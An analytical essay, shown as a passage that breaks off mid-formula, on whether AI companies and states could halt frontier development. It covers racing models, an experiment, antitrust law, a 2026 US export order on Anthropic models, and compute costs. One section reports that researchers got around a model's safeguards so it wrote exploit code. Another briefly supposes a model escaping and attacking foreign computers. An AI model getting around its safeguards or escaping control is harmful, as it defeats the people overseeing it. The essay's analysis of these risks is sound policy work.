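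The contest's large share partly reflects the model's assumptions. Gan set the contest's strength so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, and took the 75% catastrophe risk from racing from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The share also depends on the order in which the pressures are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, those figures fall to 69% and 20%. The contest therefore matters in every version, but the model cannot show that it outweighs everything else.

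One result suggests that a company can reduce the risk by stopping alone, which the companies argue is pointless. If one of the three cuts its research to almost nothing, the others cut theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That fall of 18 percentage points is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it would be worth having. It depends on the prize being large, though. If the prize is smaller, rivals may respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

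Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. If it led each company to raise its safety spending from 5% of compute to 25%, racing companies would respond by putting more compute into capabilities, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

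In Gan's model, companies slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because then none of them can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

### What people do in a simulated race

In these models, companies are assumed to calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race for money. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company, and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

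A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

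In any single round, two players earn more if both play unsafe than if both play safe, so one round is not a prisoner's dilemma. But the whole game is close to one at the two higher risk levels. Over nine rounds, the game's expected length, two players who always play safe earn 59 units each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 61 each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. However, a player whose rival always plays safe can take the whole prize with a single unsafe choice.

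From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The lack of difference between the 60% and 90% groups fits poorly with an earlier model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled a short race in which unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Once the risk of a setback passes 33%, everyone would be better off if all developed safely, but safe behaviour wins out only above 78%. The experiment had different stakes, but its 60% group falls between those thresholds and its 90% group above them, so the model suggests that the 90% group should have behaved more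 safely.

People responded more to each other. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were roughly twice as high if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. All these findings come from exploratory analyses. The setback hit only the winner, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

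### Newcomers, disagreement and antitrust law

All these models fix the number of competitors at the start. But two companies that paced successfully would earn good profits, which could attract new companies that had made no promise to pace. Gan's figures suggest that new entrants might make companies less willing to delay, because the reduction in hazard that a racing company demands for a month's delay rises from 0.050 with two companies to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four.

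The models also assume that everyone agrees about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's condition has to hold for each company separately, so if companies disagree, the least worried one could determine whether pacing lasts. This matters because Zuckerberg complains about talk of "doom" while his rivals call for restraint.

Antitrust law can also deter companies from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause could look like one of these. As Felstead explains, a company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because the offence requires an agreement. Companies that make a formal pact to pause run a serious risk,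 and the features that would make the pact work, such as commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence that an agreement exists.

Defending a pause in court on safety grounds might not work. When an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states, so they may advise against a pause that a court would eventually allow.

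The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They relied largely on the other company heads' public endorsements of the essay the day it was published. They also cited the employees' July statement, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

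If that argument succeeds, it will affect more than formal pacts. Companies can pace themselves in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe without a contract, by watching each other and responding. But rivals already racing have to signal somehow that they would slow down together, and under the lawsuit's theory such signals are themselves the agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

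Congress could remove this obstacle. An article in Lawfare suggests protecting safety cooperation as the law already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would go further because, as Felstead points out, obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Antitrust law is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a pause that a government imposes than to one that companies organise themselves. In September 2026, however, the American government did not want to impose one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause".

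## When would a state stop if its rival might not?

Bessent's remark relies on a common argument that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. According to this argument, China will build it if the United States does not, and being dominated would be worse than the risks of building it, so the United States has to build it first. China can reason the same way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes the argument, quotes a proponent of racing who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

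If all of that holds for both states, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But a state that loses control of superintelligence may fare worse than one whose rival wins. The conclusion therefore depends on how bad and how likely each outcome is.

### Pausing or racing at a 15% risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how much a state must fear losing control of superintelligence before pausing serves its own interest. Two states each choose to race or pause, and one of them eventually wins. Their model has four variables:

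- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0, losing the race costs nothing, and at 1, the winner takes all.
- C is the cost of losing control, in multiples of the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1, because extinction may be worse than victory is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint decides who wins.

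A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. If the winner loses control of its AI, both score −C. The risk of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

As a simplified example, suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1, and a state that races alone is sure to win unless a catastrophe occurs.

| State A | State B | A's expected score | If C = 1 | If C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
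| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Races | Races | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.025 |

When C is 1, A does better by racing whatever B does. Once C exceeds about 2.3, A does better by pausing if B pauses, so mutual pausing can be stable. But if B races, A gains 0.425 by racing too, however large C is, because B's racing already exposes both states to the 15% risk and A cannot reduce it by pausing. Mutual racing therefore remains stable too.

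A more fearful state needs less trust in its rival to pause. If C is 3, A should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that B will. That threshold falls to 52% if C is 5 and to 27% if C is 10.

In the full model, a lone racer is not certain to win. With σ at 0.1, it beats an equally capable rival that pauses about 82% of the time. The cautious state wins the rest, and wins safely, so pausing now reduces the chance of catastrophe a little even against a racer. A state that is frightened enough will therefore pause whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes:

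- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it does not.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.
- **Harmony:** both states pause.

Their formulas give these ranges of C when W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The second column assumes a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing.

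| Outcome | Equal states | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Subversion | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

In the formulas, being nearly level has mixed effects, although Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks then. Equal states can sustain a mutual pause at a C of 1.6, compared with 3.6 for unequal states, because neither equal state is desperate to catch up. But equal states can also stay stuck in a race until C reaches 8.9, whereas a state that is well ahead stops racing at 1.4.

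The other two variables, W and σ, have simpler effects. For equal states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the C at which a mutual pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces it by about as much, and also reduces the C at which harmony begins from 8.9 to 2.2.

The main objection to this model is that its "pause" is not a halt. Even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, and the 0.5 in the simplified example is each state's chance of being the one that does. In a real halt, neither state builds it, and the balance of power stays roughly as it is now. If a state values that balance at only 0.2, C has to exceed 4.3 before restraint can hold, but at 0.7 a C of 1 is enough. A state that is content with its position is therefore much easier to stop than one that expects superintelligence to reverse its decline.

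The 15% figure matters just as much. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. If a government puts the risk from racing at 5% rather than 15%, the threshold in the simplified example rises from 2.3 to 9, and at 30% it falls to 0.7.

### How much a head start is worth

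*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result with a simpler model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between a baseline speed and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

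Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2. The left side is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, but if c is 3, they are in a stag hunt. As in the simplified example above, a country never gains by holding back alone, because it incurs c anyway.

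Abraham and colleagues then model the race over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. With the numbers above and c at 1, accelerating alone has a net attraction of 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and each country keeps to one policy throughout, restraint is stable only if holding back together earns at least 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the required difference rises to 0.8. Threats to punish cheating also work better while AGI is distant, because a country that wins the race no longer has to fear them.

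This gives some support to the idea that agreement gets harder with time, because the prize matters more relative to ordinary business as AGI comes closer. But the result also requires that holding back together be more profitable than accelerating alone, and that is not obvious. If c is large enough to outweigh the prize, the difficulty disappears. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), which presents a later RAND model, also finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

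The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that both governments see the same danger. Suppose one puts c at 3 and the other at 1. The second accelerates whatever its rival does. The first knows this and accelerates too, although it would much prefer that neither did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the countries' choices.

### Would a state want to win?

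Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They derive this from the assumptions people use to justify racing. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state, that state might attack the data centres and chip factories before anyone finished building it. A system able to defeat foreign armies would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in command of it could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might not save American democracy. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody race.

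Inspections would not have to be perfect. As in the simplified example, the more a state stands to lose in a race, the less certain it has to be that its rival is complying.

Even so, a state can fear superintelligence and still decide to build it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that the two countries could agree not to build it, but the agreement would change the American decision only if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

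They think inspectors could manage this because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic uses Claude, a commercial product, to write most of its code, so the same models and data centres can serve ordinary customers and help build the next models.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe and changes its payoffs one at a time. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes.

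| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers that better alignment alone would not prevent, including war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a state that would continue regardless of the results.

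The second change reflects doubts that the winner would dominate. The winner might need a large lead to do so, and a large lead would be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies in 2025 could not stop a determined state from stealing their models, so a rival might catch up by theft.

These two changes only make racing alone as good as mutual restraint. The last change, from 3 to 5, turns the game into a stag hunt, and it depends on how much the states would gain by working together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would give states more time to deal with the dangers and lower the risk of war, but they do not estimate how likely cooperation is. They also take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely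 to do so.

Some people argue that a state should race because superintelligence is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this depends on several assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. Even then, it would have extra time only while the lead lasted, and a rival that feared defeat would have a strong reason to shorten it.

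### Stopping a rival by sabotage

A state that cannot trust its rival might threaten it instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to disable any that came close to giving its owner dominance. States would use covert sabotage and cyberattacks, with strikes on data centres as a last resort. If every state expected such an attack, none would gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into lasting dominance.

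Deterrence makes racing less attractive even if neither side believes the other's promises. In the simplified example with C at 1, racing alone is worth 0.70 and mutual pausing is worth 0.5. If sabotage had a 29% chance of leaving the lone racer with nothing, racing alone would be worth slightly less than mutual pausing.

A threat of war to stop a rival's AI research is hard to make believable at the right time. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over what looks like harmless research. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would then be weakest early on, when stopping is safest, and would grow more believable only as time ran out.

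Threats to attack a rival's AI projects could also become more dangerous to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to protect their most important AI projects much better, perhaps with the help of AI. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model there. Attacks on large data centres also wouldn't stop people from finding better algorithms, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to delay progress rather than end it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up threatening each other with sabotage by default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable that would be.

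Deterrence might work best alongside an agreement. It could give states time to negotiate and less reason to sign and then cheat. But a sabotage campaign could destroy whatever trust the negotiators had built.

### When the option closes

Competitive lock-in most resembles preemption, where a state would break an agreement even if it expected its rival to keep it. In the trust range, two states may race just as hard, but only because neither is sure the other would keep an agreement.

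According to Roussel and colleagues, preemption is most likely when the states are nearly level, expect the winner to take all and see little danger in losing control. The first condition depends on chips, talent and algorithms, and a larger gap would make the leader more willing to pause but the state behind less willing. The other two are beliefs about a technology that nobody has built yet, so arguments and events can change them. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum persuaded governments that a lead in AI would be hard to turn into dominance, W would fall and restraint would become easier, even if nobody became more afraid of AI.

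Roussel and colleagues think governments are already becoming more afraid. They cite the 2023 open letter, President Biden's order on AI safety and the national AI safety institutes that followed. These examples are weak evidence of how much governments would give up. President Trump later revoked the order, and a state gives up very little to set up a safety institute compared with a halt. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

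For either government to stop, both would have to fear a race more than they wanted to win it, and each would have to know that the other did. A government that privately reached this view would still race if it thought its rival had not. Events could also make governments more willing to race. If a country won a war because of AI, governments would have more reason to think that the winner of the race takes all, and several years without a serious accident could persuade them that losing control of AI is unlikely.

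## What changes when AI is treated as national security?

A government's beliefs about AI depend partly on which officials handle it. In June 2026 the US government twice treated frontier AI as a national security matter, with opposite results. On 5 June President Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". A week later, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from every customer.

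Treating AI as national security means seeing it mainly as a source of power over rival states, and only secondarily as a product or a scientific project. This could make a halt much harder to argue for, but it could also give the decision to the agencies best able to enforce one.

### How the framing took hold

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Aschenbrenner applied the idea of a race with China to AGI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". The Future of Life Institute published a reply objecting that such a race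 makes sense only if someone can win it, and that Aschenbrenner himself called controlling systems much smarter than humans an unsolved problem.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb.

The US government did not fully adopt this view at once. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a forum post written after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, argued that most officials saw a general technology race rather than a struggle for survival. Some officials have since gone further. On 30 June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

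China's government also connects AI with power, which it understands broadly. According to the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, the government wants AI in consumer products and factories as well as in surveillance and the armed forces. Transformer reports evidence that the American account of a race is wrong about China's priorities. If so, the United States may be refusing to halt development because of a race in which China is only partly competing.

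### Why a halt starts to look like disarmament

Someone who wants to halt a dangerous product has to show that its dangers outweigh its benefits. If the product is a weapon, they also have to show that the enemy will stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, treating AI as a matter of national security raises W, the advantage a government expects the winner to have.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, takes this argument furthest in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He thinks the world may already have lost the power to stop AI, because states will not restrain a technology that they associate with survival and military advantage. He recommends limits that each country would want whatever its rivals did, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. Amir gives good reasons why Washington and Beijing distrust each other,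 but arms control usually starts from distrust, so this does not show that an agreement is impossible. He is right that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor, but inspectors could look for the large data centres needed to train one.

Secrecy would make inspection harder. The June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), called for a classified annex within 90 days and a plan for high-security computing sites to run the next generation of AI. If those sites could also train models, foreign inspectors would need to know what was happening inside, and a government would be reluctant to admit them. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy already makes pacing harder for companies to sustain. A classified project could stay hidden much longer than a commercial one.

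Agencies also develop around the race. Trump's memorandum provides for a reserve of outside AI experts, a training curriculum and a test range for military and intelligence uses. People whose jobs depend on winning have a reason to oppose stopping. For now, this is more a prediction than a finding. The computing sites and the test range depend on funding from Congress, and a later president could replace Trump's memorandum, just as it replaced President Biden's.

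Military dependence may last longer. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces rely on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The military's relations with Anthropic, a leading developer, were already bad. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

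A halt would conflict with the memorandum's requirement that agencies speed up their purchasing so that security staff get the newest models as soon as the public does. An army that plans around a steady supply of better models would lose the improvements it expected, even if it kept every system it had. The rule against disabling models doesn't itself conflict with a halt, which would leave existing models in use.

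### The June order to Anthropic

The government did not publish its order of 12 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can notify a company by letter that it needs an export licence, and that the department keeps these letters confidential. Most of the details come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

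| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defence against cyberattacks. |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. |
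| 26 June | Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5. |

The controls lasted 18 days. The government imposed them after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but its claim is easier to check because it named the models. A senior administration official said the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns had led to the order, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's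 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Sobhan reports, citing a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters, that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

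The order restricted who could use two finished models. It did not halt development, and none of these accounts mentions a limit on training. It applied to one company while the others kept working, although OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. For two weeks the order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models, which may have slowed development slightly, though that was not its stated purpose.

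The episode still shows how quickly a government can act without passing a new law. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced that evening that it was complying, although it thought the order was a mistake.

However, the order's legal basis may be weak. The department relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule meant to prevent exports to foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before controlled an AI model itself, and that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A court might reject a similar order, especially one meant to last for years.

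Reactions to the order also suggest a drawback. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for Europe to secure its own AI. If Europe responds by building frontier models, a later halt will have to bind more developers. Anthropic objected to the process, but not to government having the power to block unsafe releases. It wanted that power set out in statute, with transparent rules based on technical facts.

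### What the governments wrote down

Trump's public statements changed over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

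Trump's condition about China rules out the US stopping alone. Taken literally, it allows a halt that also binds China, because neither country would fall behind. But Trump has not proposed one, and his administration's formal steps favor continued development. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI, to coordinate federal work on the technology. Its stated aim is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect and improve Americans' lives, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent, who had ruled out a pause in September, is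 also a member.

The United States and China put little in writing about restraint. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they published nearly identical commitments to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, since Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But the dialogue doesn't commit either country to slowing AI development. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs".

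In October China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but would still let foreigners use them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lutnick's June order had covered that kind of remote use. Both measures concern who may have the technology, and neither limits how fast domestic companies improve it.

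After Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this. Even a written promise of this kind would govern only how armies use AI, leaving developers free to build stronger models.

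### Could security agencies enforce a halt?

People who want a halt have reasons to welcome the security agencies' involvement. Companies say they cannot stop alone, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to stop together. A government order would solve both problems for every company in the country. The June order applied to a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so officials who invoke national security will sometimes accept commercial costs that other regulators might not.

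Security agencies could also do much of the inspecting. Companies and governments already trust their staff with secrets, so a government inspector could examine a developer's algorithms without revealing them to its competitors. During the June suspension, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic has since promised government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. In his memorandum, Trump told intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, and other agencies to help companies vet staff and protect their models from theft. He ordered this work to win the race, but a halt would need it too. Spies could look for hidden training runs, and better security would make it harder for anyone not taking part in the halt to steal a model and improve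 it.

Finally, security officials are used to negotiating with enemies. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the path to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Some relevant institutions are already interested. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on monitoring arms agreements, published *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). On this view, Ratcliffe's comparison with nuclear weapons helps the case for a halt, because rival governments negotiate about nuclear weapons.

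The argument is more convincing about what the agencies could do than about what they would choose to do. Their choice depends largely on whether officials think the main threat is a rival with AI or the AI itself. If they fear the rival, they will use their powers to build faster and keep the results from foreigners. In June the administration worried that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence services might misuse the models, and it let the models return to the market once Anthropic had agreed to its terms. The memorandum's stated goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". Among the year's written commitments between the two governments, the dialogue and the incident channel come closest to treating AI as a shared danger.

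The security framing has not by itself ruled out a halt, because a president could redirect the existing agencies much faster than anyone could build new ones. Redirecting them will become harder if commanders come to rely on each new generation of models. An American order to halt would bind only developers within American reach. Beijing would have to give its own companies a similar order, and each government would have to let the other inspect some of the sites it most wants to keep secret.

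## How many actors must a halt bind as costs fall?

If Washington and Beijing both ordered a halt today, they would reach nearly every company close to the frontier. But matching a given model takes less computing every year, so in a few years the same orders might miss several developers able to build a model as strong as today's best. The number of actors a halt must bind therefore depends on which costs fall and how fast.

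### Cheaper to follow, dearer to lead

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may mean any of three costs, and one of them is rising.

| Cost | Recent trend | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model of a given ability | Falls about 13-fold a year | Who can run such a model |
| Training a model of a given ability | Falls, perhaps 10-fold a year | Who can catch up with today's leaders |
| Training the strongest model | Rises, with compute growing about 3.5-fold a year | Who can lead |

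The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when an ability is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

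This is the price of using a model, and it can fall even while training gets more expensive. Developers can make a small model cheaper to run by training it for longer or on a larger model's outputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute for running a model to a tenth in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The price of use is therefore weak evidence of how many companies could build a model themselves.

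Leading the field has become so expensive that very few organisations can afford it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

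A halt has to bind any newcomer that reaches the frontier, as well as the current leaders. The frontier stays where it is during a halt, so a newcomer that reaches it is level with everyone else and could go further. While the race continues, a newcomer that matches today's best model in three years will still be far behind, and the leaders can ignore it.

### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to train today. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the time until the same ability needs only 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth as much, is

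years = log(100) / log(r)

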